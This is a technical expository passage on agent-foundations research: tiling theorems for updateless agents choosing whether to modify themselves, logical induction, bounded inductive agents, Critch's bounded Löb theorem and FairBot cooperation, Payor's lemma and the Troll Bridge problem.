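The assumption is that rewiring oneself to do f is worth as much as pretending to rewire oneself and then doing f anyway. It would fail if the hitchhiker's driver rescued people who had rewired themselves to pay but left behind people who would have paid without rewiring.

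The remaining assumptions concern two descriptions of what the agent might do at o′. Let J, for "joint", be the action at o′ in the pair with the highest expected utility, among all pairs of a non-self-modifying action at o and an action at o′. Let S, for "single", be the action at o′ with the highest expected utility when judged alone, which is the action UDT 1.0 takes. The agent may not know which actions fit these descriptions.

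*Faith in Joint Argmax* concerns the value of J. ("Argmax" means the option that gives the maximum.) If the agent supposes only that it will do J at o′, whatever J is, the best action at o must look at least as good as the best pair does when both actions are specified.

By *Action Coordination*, the agent is certain that J and S are the same action. By *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*, it is certain that it will do S at o′. It knows its rule for choosing, but not necessarily which action the rule will select.

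From these assumptions, Demski and colleagues conclude that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. The proof orders a series of expected utilities, from that of the self-modifying action to that of the agent's best ordinary action. If all the assumptions hold, each is at least as high as the one before it. The last column gives the values for the button game with q = 0.2, where the modification remains attractive.

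| Expected utility of | Why it is at least as high as the line above | Button game |
|---|---|---|
| m at o | | $10 |
| m̂ at o and f at o′ | Fine-Grained Fairness makes them equal | $10 |
| the best ordinary action at o, with f at o′ | m̂ is one of the ordinary actions | $10 |
| the best pair of actions | f is one of the possible responses at o′ | $10 |
| the best ordinary action at o, with J at o′ | Faith in Joint Argmax | $10 |
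| the best ordinary action at o, with S at o′ | Action Coordination makes them equal | $4 |
| the best ordinary action at o | Knowledge of Decision Procedure makes them equal | $4 |

The game violates Action Coordination, which requires the agent to be certain that J and S are the same. The agent can see from the payoffs that the best pair is two greens, so it knows that J is green. It also knows that it will do S, but it gives S only a 0.2 chance of being green. The assumption still fails at q = 0.6, because the agent is not certain that S is green.

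An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix, uses a stronger form of Action Coordination, in which the agent must be certain that learning any one of its other responses would leave its best choice unchanged. This condition fails for every q in the button game, because the best reply to either colour is the same colour. The main version, by contrast, allows the agent with q = 1 to trust itself. The appendix version gives a slightly stronger conclusion, that the self-modifying action is no better than its own outward copy.

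### How narrow the permitted changes are

Theorem 3 partly satisfies the Vingean principle, since the agent can trust its choice at o′ without knowing what that choice will be. But Limited Self-Modification is a severe restriction, because the theorem covers only an agent that considers replacing one of its responses with a fixed one. The proof-based parent was meant to approve a successor that would reason for itself in every situation.

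The conclusion does not automatically extend to larger changes. Suppose the button game has three tries and pays $10 for three greens, $5 for three reds and nothing otherwise. The agent is certain that it will choose red on the other two tries, and it uses the payoffs to value choices it does not expect to make. If any one try is fixed at red, the best choice for the other two is red on both, and red is also the best single choice. Action Coordination therefore holds, as do the other assumptions. Consistent with the theorem, forcing green on one other try gains nothing, because the remaining try would still be red. But if the agent could choose green now and force green on both other tries, it would get $10 instead of $5.

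Demski and colleagues expect that later work can relax the restriction significantly but not completely. An agent that learns from experience cannot find out whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because at any time it has seen only some of the consequences.

They also hope to apply tiling theorems to trust between different agents, such as people deciding whether to trust an AI system, or an AI system letting people modify it. The definition of trust fits both cases, but in these theorems the two agents have the same prior and the same utility function, so the theorems don't cover trust between agents that disagree about facts or goals.

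### Beliefs about one's own expectations

Demski and colleagues admit two weaknesses in Theorem 3, both concerning what the agent must know about itself. They assign both to the study of bounded rationality and embedded agency. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) surveyed the problems of embedded agency informally in *Embedded Agency*. An embedded agent is part of the environment it reasons about, so its models must fit inside that environment and it must also reason about itself.

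One weakness is that the assumptions place expected utilities inside other expected utilities. To be certain that it will do S, the agent needs beliefs about which action maximises its own expected utility, and the probabilistic liar shows how such beliefs can go wrong. Demski and colleagues suggest working within the reflective distribution of Christiano and colleagues. They concede that the improved theorem would still be somewhat unrealistic, because no program can compute that distribution.

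The reflective distribution would supply much of the self-knowledge the proof needs. It can describe its own values to any finite precision, so when one action beats the others by an ordinary margin, the agent can be certain which action is best. Exact ties would remain a problem, and another difficulty arises when the agent's self-knowledge is good.

Suppose the agent is certain that it will choose green on the second try. "I choose red on the second try" then has probability 0, so the expected utility given that choice is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by 0. The proof begins by calculating the expected utility of a forced response, which is undefined for exactly those modifications that would make the agent do something it is certain it would not otherwise do. An agent that is less certain of its choices can evaluate these modifications, but in the button game its uncertainty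 also gives it a reason to modify itself.

*coherent care* considers several remedies for the undefined values. An agent could refuse any action to which it gives probability 0, but then a problem in which all other actions have probability 0 could force it into any action. Demski prefers to add a tremble, which makes the agent take every action with at least a small probability, and to study the limit as this probability goes to 0. In the button game, a 1% chance of pressing red by mistake on the second try makes pressing green on the first try worth $9.90. Rewiring is worth $10 if it also removes the tremble, so the agent prefers it by 10 cents, and this preference disappears only in the limit.

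### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

The other weakness is Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires the agent to give the description "whatever comes out best" at least as high an expected utility as it gives the best option under its own name. This is stronger than the trivial claim that the option with the highest value has the highest value. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle, because the agent may not know its later action but must value it as well as if it did.

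Suppose there are two possible actions at o′, and the same action at o is best with either. Combined with that action, the first has an expected utility of 0.8 and the second 0.6. The agent's beliefs about its own expected utilities are less precise than this, and it thinks each action is equally likely to be the better one. If learning which is better would tell it nothing else, it values J at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, but Faith in Joint Argmax requires at least 0.8. If the other assumptions hold, the agent estimates that it would gain 0.1 by forcing the first action now.

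*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated follow-up, points out that the proof uses the assumption only once, so a shortfall of 0.1 makes self-modification look better by at most 0.1. But the shortfall can be large. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* uses matching pennies against a predictor as the environment that punishes whatever the agent does. In this game, an agent that follows causal decision theory overrates each action by 0.5. UDT avoids this particular mistake because, given that it chooses heads, it expects the predictor to have foreseen heads.

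Better self-knowledge would also help an agent satisfy Faith in Joint Argmax. In the example with 0.8 and 0.6, an agent that knew its own expected utilities to one decimal place would know which action J was and would value it at 0.8. But trust in an action the agent already knows is not Vingean. Without this knowledge, the agent can satisfy the assumption only if it has some other reason to think that its later choice will be as good as the best one it can now name.

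It may also overrate itself. Faith in Joint Argmax sets only a lower limit, so an agent that valued J at 0.9 would satisfy it and see no reason to force either action. All the expected utilities in the theorem are the agent's own, and the proof does not require them to be accurate. An agent that meets the conditions of Theorem 3 will therefore leave its later choices alone, but those choices may still be bad.

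Like Theorem 2, this theorem assumes most of the trust. Together, Faith in Joint Argmax, Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure imply that if the agent leaves its choice at o′ open, it expects to do at least as well as the best pair of choices it could fix now, so it has nothing to gain by fixing a pair.

Theorem 3 still improves on Theorem 2 because it separates the trust into claims that one can examine individually. Knowledge of Decision Procedure is a correct belief about how the agent works. Action Coordination depends on the decision problem and on what the agent expects of itself, and the button game shows how it can fail. Faith in Joint Argmax has the same role as the soundness schema had for the proof-based parent. It lets the agent infer from "my later self will choose this because it came out best" that "this will be at least as good as anything I could choose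 for it". Löb's theorem does not rule this assumption out, but Demski and colleagues do not derive it from a theory of how the agent forms its beliefs.

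## Tiling without logical omniscience

An updateless agent without logical omniscience still needs a prior, and a logical inductor is the obvious source. A logical inductor also learns its own prices, and Theorem 3 depends heavily on such self-knowledge. In the last part of *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues explain why combining updatelessness with logical induction does not work yet and sketch some possible repairs. A later manuscript claims to make the combination work by letting the agent learn from experience.

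### Choosing from beliefs formed before thinking

For a logical inductor, the prior would be its prices on some early day, which can be almost anything. Suppose that on day 1 it prices "7 × 8 = 54" at $0.90. An updateless agent that started from these prices might still pay $0.80 for a bet on 54 after calculating the product. In the discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, a critic of updatelessness points out that such an agent's policy always looks best from its own prior, which is no reason to trust the policy if the prior is arbitrary.

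Prices from a later day would reflect more information, but an updateless agent can also know too much. If the predictor in counterfactual mugging used a distant digit of π instead of a coin, an agent would refuse to pay if its prior already settled that the digit was a losing one. In *coherent care*, Demski says that one of the main philosophical questions for UDT is which mathematical truths the prior should include.

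Demski and colleagues want the agent to use its later thinking whenever that is to its advantage. They illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased and every bias is equally likely beforehand. The predictor shows the agent some practice flips before the flip that counts. The agent must pay $10 if that final flip lands heads. Suppose the practice flips indicate a 95% chance of heads.

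- In version A, the predictor pays the $100 on tails if the agent would have paid on heads after seeing these same practice flips. Paying is then worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so the agent should refuse. It should pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11.
- In version B, the chance of receiving the $100 on tails is the agent's overall probability of paying, across all the practice flips it might have seen. The prior gives tails a probability of one half, so the agent should pay whatever the practice flips were.

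UDT gives both answers from the same prior. It uses the practice flips in version A because its choice after one set of flips hardly affects how likely each set is or what it can expect after another set, so choosing from the prior leads to the same action as choosing from updated beliefs. In the paper's words, UDT "behaves updatefully unless it thinks it has a good reason not to".

Ideally, an inductor would treat the results of its own thinking like practice flips. But UDT requires a list of possible observations, and it isn't obvious what those are when an agent just thinks for longer.

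### Making a belief state small enough to reason about

Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's entire belief state, a list of prices, as its observation. A policy then assigns an action to each possible list, and the agent needs a probability for each list to compare policies. A logical inductor cannot supply these probabilities, because it prices only finitely many sentences on any day. A sentence stating all those prices would be longer than any sentence it mentioned, so it would not be among the sentences priced that day. Lists for later days are longer still.

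Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian logical induction tries to solve this problem. It starts with an ordinary logical inductor whose prices each day obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not". A sentence is small on day n if the inductor prices it that day, and large otherwise. As long as the number of small sentences grows faster than any polynomial, one can set the prices of large sentences freely without violating the logical induction criterion. Eisenstat uses this freedom to assign probabilities to future price lists.

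Let L be a complete list of possible prices, let L(φ) be the price it gives to φ, and let "m: L" be the large sentence "the original inductor's prices on day m are L". The new prices ℙₙ follow four rules:

1. Small sentences keep their original prices, rounded so that only finitely many lists are possible on each day. The rounding must become more accurate quickly.
2. For any later day m, ℙₙ(φ | m: L) = L(φ).
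3. If the condition mentions lists for several later days, the latest one decides.
4. Today's price is the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities: ℙₙ(φ) = Σ ℙₙ(n+1: L) × L(φ), where the sum covers every possible list L for day n + 1.

When day n + 1 comes and the prices turn out to be L, the new price of φ is exactly what the old prices gave it conditional on L. The inductor's thinking has become Bayesian updating on an observation, so UDT can apply. (The deductive process must also report each day's price list eventually.)

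The second rule is the exact form of van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which the probabilistic liar threatens to make inconsistent. Let J be equivalent to "the price of J on day m is below 0.7", and suppose that L gives J a price of exactly 0.7. If the prices on day m are L, then J is false, but by the second rule the probability of J given L is 0.7. The rules avoid a contradiction only because they require large sentences to obey just propositional logic, and the link between L and J depends on arithmetic. Any extra constraint that made large sentences respect this link would cause a contradiction.

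The fourth rule allows many different probability assignments to tomorrow's price lists. Suppose the price of φ is $0.60 today and three lists are possible for tomorrow, in which its price is $0.90, $0.60 and $0.30. The inductor could give the first and last lists probability one half each, or it could give the middle one probability 1. Assigning probability 1 to unchanged prices always satisfies the rule, but then every price change is an event to which the inductor had given probability 0. This assignment also conflicts with the inductor's small beliefs, which come to predict changes. Demski and colleagues therefore regard the proposal as incomplete. They also suggest a version without rounding, which replaces the sum with an integral over price lists within a shrinking distance of each other.

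### Conditioning on a response to an enormous observation

UDT 1.0 also has to evaluate sentences such as "in belief state L, I pay the driver", which is large because it contains L. The agent may have sensible small beliefs about paying in general, but Eisenstat's rules don't extend them to this particular case. Demski and colleagues suggest two further constraints for this purpose.

One is coherence for real-valued quantities. The expectation of A + B should equal the sum of the expectations of A and B, even when large sentences are involved. A logical inductor satisfies this in the long run for quantities that an efficient program can list, but the logical induction criterion does not constrain the large sentences.

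Martín Soto proposed the other constraint, universal instantiation. If the agent gives probability 0.95 to "in every belief state, paying leads to rescue", it should give at least 0.95 to the same claim about L, however long L is. The agent could then apply general knowledge about the consequences of actions to the sentences that UDT needs. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these constraints would let UDT 1.0 work under logical uncertainty, and that a tiling theorem would follow, but they prove neither.

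The ideas build partly on joint work by Soto and Demski, "Logically Updateless Decision-Making" (2023). *Understanding Trust* reports that they found additional rationality conditions under which one can at least define UDT for a reasoner like a logical inductor, but that the resulting version was "not a very good one" and led to no tiling theorem. It does not explain in detail why, but the later proposals are all meant to make the agent's beliefs about its own possible responses more sensible, and Theorem 3 relies on those beliefs.

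### Agents that test promises

A separate theory avoids some of these difficulties by judging choices on the rewards they bring. Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer introduced bounded rational inductive agents in "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" (2023). Such an agent faces a series of decisions. In each, it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives it. Competing hypotheses each recommend an option to the agent and promise a reward for taking it.

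Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.6 from its own choice, and a hypothesis promises 0.8 for option B. The agent must try B on some of these occasions and keep a running total of the rewards minus the promises. If B yields 0.7 on average, the total falls by about 0.1 per test, without bound, so the agent may ignore the hypothesis. If B yields 0.85, the total does not fall without bound, and from some point on the agent must expect at least 0.8 from its own choices. It cannot meet this requirement merely by raising its estimates, because they must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.

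The agent only has to test hypotheses simple enough to run within its computing limits. It doesn't have to know what reward an untried option would have given, or calculate the consequences of its beliefs. This makes the theory attractive for replacing the self-knowledge that Theorem 3 assumes.

### A claim that the error averages out

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* combines these agents with Bayesian logical induction. The manuscript has no named author or date, but it is probably by Eduard Kapelko. It appears on the personal website of a researcher who signs as Ed and lists a paper on cyclic ablation among current projects, and the site's description of that paper matches the experiments in *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025). The manuscript cites a text by Demski dated 16 September 2025, so it must be later than that. It shows no sign of peer review, and its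 arguments need checking.

A shortfall in Faith in Joint Argmax adds at most the same amount to the appeal of self-modification, so the manuscript tries to make the shortfall disappear through learning. As in Theorem 3, the agent responds to two observations, o and o′. Each pair of responses has a fixed true value. On each round the agent makes both responses and receives a reward. Its regret is the value of the best pair minus the value of the pair it chose.

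For each pair, some hypothesis recommends it and promises slightly less than its true value. The pair's rewards bear out that promise, so the agent must come to expect nearly the value of the best pair. The agent's rewards must also match its expectations, so its average regret tends to 0. If the second-best pair is worse by some fixed amount, the proportion of rounds on which the agent fails to choose the best pair also tends to 0.

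The remaining steps require two conditions. The first is that the agent's probabilities for events that matter to its choice, such as "this action is really the best", are not wrong by a fixed amount on average over any easily recognisable series of rounds. Traders can enforce this. If an event happens on 30% of the rounds in such a series, but a contract paying $1 when it happens always costs $0.20, a trader who stakes 5% of its wealth each time multiplies its wealth by more than 20,000 over 4,000 rounds.

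The second condition, value tracking, is that the average reward must approach a pair's true value on the rounds when the agent chooses that pair, and on any easily recognisable selection of those rounds. No trader can enforce this, since it is a fact about the environment.

### Independent branches

Action Coordination, the step at which the button game fails, still needs an assumption about the decision problem. The manuscript at first uses three:

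- **Branch independence.** The probability of each response at o′ is the same whatever the agent does at o, and vice versa.
- **Dominance.** One ordinary action at o is best whatever the agent does at o′.
- **Honesty.** Of all the actions available at o, self-modifying ones included, an ordinary one has the highest true value.

The manuscript gives an example in which branch independence fails. Action A is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the response at o′, and action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better by 0.1 whichever response occurs. But if choosing A makes the bad response certain and choosing B makes the good one certain, the agent values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with the predictor in place of the other response. Branch independence therefore excludes the cases in which an agent's choice is evidence about what it does elsewhere, and these cases are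 much of the reason for studying UDT. The button game satisfies branch independence when the current choice does not affect q, but it violates dominance, because the best reply to each colour is the same colour.

The honesty assumption is a more serious problem. The theorem is supposed to show that self-modification looks no better than the best ordinary action, apart from an error that averages out, but honesty already assumes that self-modification *is* no better. It then remains only to show that the agent's estimates become accurate, so this part of the manuscript is a result about learning and doesn't explain why an agent would choose not to modify itself.

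A variant drops branch independence and requires only that the action the agent actually takes be the best reply to every response at o′. It still requires honesty and still excludes the button game. According to the manuscript, the variant may not cover the problem with the best result for the agent.

### Exploring every pair

The manuscript's most interesting proposal replaces all three assumptions with a commitment to explore. The agent must try every combination of an ordinary action at o and a response at o′ infinitely often, but on a shrinking proportion of rounds. In the button game, it would try all four colour combinations, learn that two greens give the highest reward, and choose them on nearly every round after that.

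Fine-Grained Fairness implies that a self-modifying action is worth the same as the pair consisting of its outward copy and the response it would have forced. That pair is in the table, so it cannot be worth more than the best pair. The agent already obtains nearly the value of the best pair on average, so rewriting itself can gain it almost nothing on average. It also never has to try an irreversible modification to find this out, because it can test the harmless pair instead.

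However, this method requires the decision to repeat indefinitely with the same values. According to the manuscript, an agent facing a single decision cannot use it. Installing a successor may well be a one-time decision.

The agent also chooses its two responses together, looking for the best pair as UDT 1.1 would, which is why it has no trouble with the buttons. According to the manuscript, the agent values its whole committed policy at the prices of a single round and never relies on a later estimate. The manuscript presents this as an advantage, since the agent needs no beliefs about its own beliefs. But Demski and colleagues found their theorem for UDT 1.1 unsatisfying for the same reason, since a single calculation leaves no later self to trust.

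### What tracking and fairness already assume

Theorem 3 gets most of its conclusion from Fine-Grained Fairness, which it states as an equation between the agent's own expected utilities. The manuscript treats this as an equation between true values, then argues that learning will make the agent's estimates match them. Value tracking can do this only for pairs that the agent tries. A robot that often pretends to solder and then takes the train can learn what that pair is worth. Suppose it learns that the value is 0.6 but still estimates that really soldering is worth 0.8. Even if the true values are equal, none of the robot's rewards contradict the estimate, because it has never soldered. It would have to modify itself to discover the mistake.

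An agent with an unfounded fear of self-modification would at least stay as it is, but unfounded hope would lead it to change itself. The exploration proof has to exclude such hope by assuming that the agent itself believes in fairness.

The manuscript is also wrong to infer that coherence for real-valued quantities will make the agent nearly certain that one option is better than another once its estimate for the first is higher. An agent with perfectly coherent expectations might think A is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.3, and be sure that B is worth 0.5. Its expectations are then 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, but it gives only even odds to A being better.

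The manuscript also claims that its conditions on prices are necessary as well as sufficient, arguing that regret cannot average out if rewards fail to track values. But suppose the best pair has a true value of 0.9, its rewards average 0.95, and the agent chooses it every time. Then the regret is 0 on every round even though value tracking fails.

### Why a vanishing average is not enough

Even if the exploration proof were repaired, it would not rule out rare self-modifications. Suppose the agent prefers some modification by the maximum amount, 1, on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and has no such preference on other rounds. Its average preference is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. The average tends to 0, as the theorem requires, but the agent strongly prefers to modify itself on infinitely many rounds.

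A low average is a reasonable standard for mistakes that last one round, but a single lasting modification can cause losses on every later round. For example, an agent that rewrites itself on round 100 and loses 0.5 on every later round has an average loss of 0.495 by round 10,000. The theorem does not rule this out, because it averages how attractive modification looks when the agent chooses, and the modified agent may no longer satisfy the theorem's conditions. Eisenstat's theorem is stronger in this respect, since its error is small on every sufficiently late day.

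The agent is likely to be tempted to override its later choices on exploration rounds. Suppose its schedule requires it to press green first and red second. It then gets nothing, but it would get $10 if it could force its second choice to be green. The proof still works because such temptations arise on a vanishing proportion of rounds, though they never stop arising. The manuscript also does not show that the agent would want to keep its commitment to explore. The conflict between exploration and best choice, which *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* left unresolved, is still present but hidden by averaging.

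### From one inductor to two

The manuscript leaves open what happens if the successor runs its own inductor. The parent could then no longer value everything with a single set of prices, because each inductor would have its own. The manuscript suggests using the communication mechanism in Demski's "Communication & Trust" (September 2025 version). The parent would tell the successor which kinds of beliefs it must keep accurate, without predicting the successor's actions.

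In *understanding trust project update*, Demski calls that paper an incremental improvement on *Understanding Trust*. Any action in its setting may disrupt the agent, so the agent could not count on having a perfectly harmless copy of each self-modifying action to test. In February 2026 he was still trying to narrow his ideas down to an achievable next tiling theorem.

The MATS mentor profile *Abram Demski* describes a project that sets aside updateless choice. It uses two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other the progress of AI, to study when one should trust the other. An agent that updates can act on its current prices, so its poor early beliefs matter less. But it must again trust estimates it has not yet seen, and the self-trust theorem covers only later stages of the same inductor.

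## Löb-like arguments that survive in bounded and probabilistic reasoning

Arguments related to Löb's theorem apply even to agents with limited computation and probabilistic beliefs. Some of these arguments are obstacles to self-trust, while others allow agents to cooperate. The theorem itself is about proofs of any length, whereas a real program can search only up to some limit, and the theorem's direct analogue for high probabilities fails.

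### Proofs of limited length

Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof in T of at most k characters". For any one sentence φ and any one limit k, T can prove

□ₖφ → φ.

It only has to check every text of up to k characters. If one of them is a proof of φ, then φ is a theorem, and if none is, □ₖφ is false. A limit on proof length therefore seems to give the proof-based parent the assurance it needed, but nobody could carry out the check even for k = 100, because 50 symbols can form about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of that length. The parent needs one short argument that covers every limit, and Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that Löb's theorem applies to such arguments too.

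Let p(k) be a claim about a number k, and let f(k) be the length allowed for its proof. Suppose that f grows fast enough and that T proves the general assurance

for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

Then there is a number k̂ such that T proves p(k) for every k above k̂. If p(k) is false for arbitrarily large k and T proves only true statements, then T cannot prove the assurance.

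How fast f must grow depends on how many characters it takes to write the number k and to check proofs. Writing k in binary takes about lg k characters, where lg is the base-2 logarithm. If φ has a proof of at most n characters, T can prove this in at most E(n) characters. The theorem requires f(k) to eventually exceed every fixed multiple of E(c × lg k), for every constant c. Critch estimates that E(n) is roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system, so f only has to grow faster than lg k, as the square of lg k does. Some condition of this kind is necessary because if f(k) were smaller than lg k, no permitted proof could contain the number k, and the assurance would hold trivially for false claims too.

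The proof uses a limit g(k) that grows faster than lg k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). A version of the diagonal lemma supplies a formula ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". For all large k, T can reason as follows:

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
2. Then T can prove that it has one, in at most E(g(k)) characters.
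3. Together with the definition of ψ, these two proofs give a proof of p(k) of at most f(k) characters.
4. By the assurance, p(k) is true.
5. Lines 1 to 4 show that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). This is ψ(k) itself, so T has now proved ψ(k) for every large k.
6. That general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of lg k characters. So ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
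7. By line 5, p(k) is true.

The probabilistic version of Löb's proof broke down because introspection was only approximate. Here, checking a proof in line 2 takes extra characters, but the result is exact because T proves that ψ(k) has a proof within g(k), the same limit that appears in ψ(k).

### Programs that cooperate by proof

Critch applies the theorem mainly to the prisoner's dilemma. Two programs read each other's source code and then choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program called FairBotₖ looks for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects.

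When FairBotₖ plays against a copy of itself, each program seems to wait for the other until both searches run out. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, and none of them answered correctly at first. Let p(k) be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". From the source code, T can prove that for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) holds. This is the assurance with f(k) = k, so the two programs cooperate for every sufficiently large k. Critch does not calculate how large k must be.

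The agents with a reflective oracle defected even against exact copies of themselves and got 1 each, whereas the FairBots get 2 each. As long as T proves only truths, no opponent can exploit a FairBot, because there is no proof that a defector will cooperate. Since a FairBot cooperates only with programs that will in fact cooperate, no program can collect 3 by switching to defection at the last moment, although a causal decision theorist might advise one of the FairBots to do so.

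Earlier programs of this kind cooperated only with exact copies, so adding a comment to one program's code was enough to make them defect. Critch's second theorem allows the two programs to differ. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that its opponent will cooperate, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two such programs cooperate once their values of k are large. When E(n) is proportional to n, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough, which adds seven million characters to the proof limit for an opponent whose code has 1,000 characters.

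Löb's theorem hinders the proof-based parent because the parent needs assurance that its successor's theorems are true of a world that neither of them fully controls. It helps the FairBots because the theorem they prove is about their own behaviour, and they make it true by acting on it.

### Payor's lemma

Löb's proof needs introspection, which is only approximate for probabilities. Payor's lemma supports a similar kind of cooperation without it:

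If T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x.

The proof takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), a truth of logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof also needs no sentence that refers to itself, unlike Löb's.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch lets x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it will cooperate if it verifies that it will. If all the members cooperate once the group has verified its own trustworthiness, the lemma implies that they all cooperate. Nobody needs earlier evidence about the others, because the belief in cooperation supports itself. One commenter compared this to an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay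 for a project if enough others promise too, which is easier than donating unconditionally.

### Payor's lemma for high probability

Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) replaces provability with belief above a threshold. Let B(x) stand for "P(x) > c", where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9. Demski makes two assumptions:

- If T proves a, then T proves P(a) = 1.
- If T proves a → b, then T proves P(a) ≤ P(b).

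The first gives necessitation, since 1 is greater than c. The second gives weak distribution: if T *proves* a → b, then T proves B(a) → B(b). Full distribution would require the same when a → b is only probable, which fails because the uncertainties in a and a → b add up.

By Payor's lemma, if T proves B(B(x) → x) → x, then T proves x. The proof uses distribution only in line 2, where the implication is a truth of logic, so weak distribution is enough. Löb's proof must combine "if □K then Q" with "□K" when the reasoner merely believes both, so it needs full distribution as well as introspection.

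Armstrong's counterexample to the probabilistic Löb theorem does not affect this result. His reasoner believes that if P(F) ≥ 0.9, then the contradiction F holds, but the lemma would apply only if *believing* this led to F, and it does not.

Demski doubted whether his assumptions were reasonable. They are consistent, because giving every sentence probability 1 satisfies them, but nobody would want such a distribution. He therefore considered adding two more rules, that sentences T refutes have probability 0 and that P(a) + P(b) = P(a and b) + P(a or b). He did not know whether all four rules were consistent together, because the language contains the probabilistic liar.

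An argument in stages shows that the rules are consistent, provided that the theory's other axioms are true of ordinary arithmetic. The first stage consists of the ordinary numbers and any coherent interpretation of P. At each later stage, P(a) is 1 if a was true at the previous stage and 0 if it was false. Every theorem is true from some stage on, because each use of the rules requires P to be correct only about the previous stage. A contradiction is never true, so the rules cannot prove one. But consistency is not enough for an agent that acts on P, because at each stage P describes the previous stage rather than the current one.

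Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to prove the lemma for the reflective distribution of Christiano and colleagues, where P does describe the distribution's own probabilities. The proof treats "has probability 1" and "T proves" as interchangeable. Demski objected that a sentence equivalent to "my probability is below 1" must have probability 1, although it is neither provable nor true. Kumar later called the framing "somewhat confused" but stood by some of its core intuitions.

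The lemma holds for reflective distributions if "the distribution assigns probability 1 to" replaces "T proves" throughout. If a reflective distribution assigns probability 1 to the statement that P is coherent, it also assigns probability 1 to P(x) ≤ P(B(x) → x), because x implies B(x) → x by logic alone. This gives line 2. Line 5 needs only necessitation, which the reflection schema supplies, and the other lines use only ordinary logic. The result is weaker than Kumar's, since a reflective distribution can assign probability 1 to a false statement.

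This is still enough for cooperation between agents that consult the distribution. Suppose three agents have thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. Let E be "all three cooperate", let c be 0.95, and let each agent cooperate if the probability of B(E) → E exceeds its own threshold. If that probability is above 0.95, it exceeds all three thresholds and all three agents cooperate, so the distribution assigns probability 1 to B(B(E) → E) → E. By the lemma, it also assigns probability 1 to E, and therefore to B(E) → E, so all three agents cooperate. Kumar gives each agent its own credences, but the argument needs a shared distribution, because one agent's high probability does not guarantee that another's is high.

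A commenter extended the idea to unreliable agents. Suppose that once the condition is met, each of the three cooperates with probability above 0.8. Their chances of failure then add up to less than 0.6, so the probability that all three cooperate is above 0.4. A version of the lemma yields "P(E) > 0.4". As Demski pointed out, this is about the agents' estimate, so it supports expecting cooperation only if the estimate is good.

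In *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (2025), Demski calls □x belief, □x → x reliability, and □(□x → x) trust. For provability, Löb's theorem makes trust equivalent to belief. He takes this equivalence as a hint that the theorem cannot carry over to probabilities, since someone can be confident that their belief about x is accurate while giving x a low probability. A small difference in strength between two agents' theories can also prevent Löbian cooperation. Payor's lemma looks better suited to uncertain agents, but Demski did not have a general decision procedure based on it. Critch's strategy assumes that the players already know which action counts as cooperation, but an agent in a new situation would have to find a suitable x for itself.

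The choice of x also matters because beliefs can support bad outcomes in the same way. If depositors withdraw their money whenever they expect a bank run, their expectation can cause one. A commenter on Demski's post called acting on a belief in a bad x "harmful fatalism". Neither theorem distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, so that distinction has to come from the agent's goals.

### The troll's bridge

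Demski's *Troll Bridge*, whose results he credits to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent harmed by Löb's theorem. The agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying has utility 0 and crossing safely has utility 10. If the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent, a troll destroys the bridge and the utility is −10. The agent looks for proofs of the form "if I take this action, the utility is u" and takes the action with the best result it can prove, staying by default.

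Let X be "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10". The agent's theory T can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that T proves X and that the agent nevertheless crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if T also proves that crossing has some better result, such as 10.
3. T can follow the agent's program, so it proves that the agent crosses. It therefore proves that the utility is both −10 and 10, and is inconsistent.
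4. The troll destroys the bridge, and the utility is −10.

Lines 1 to 4 show that □X → X, so T proves X by Löb's theorem. The agent finds this proof and does not cross the bridge, although crossing is safe if T is consistent.

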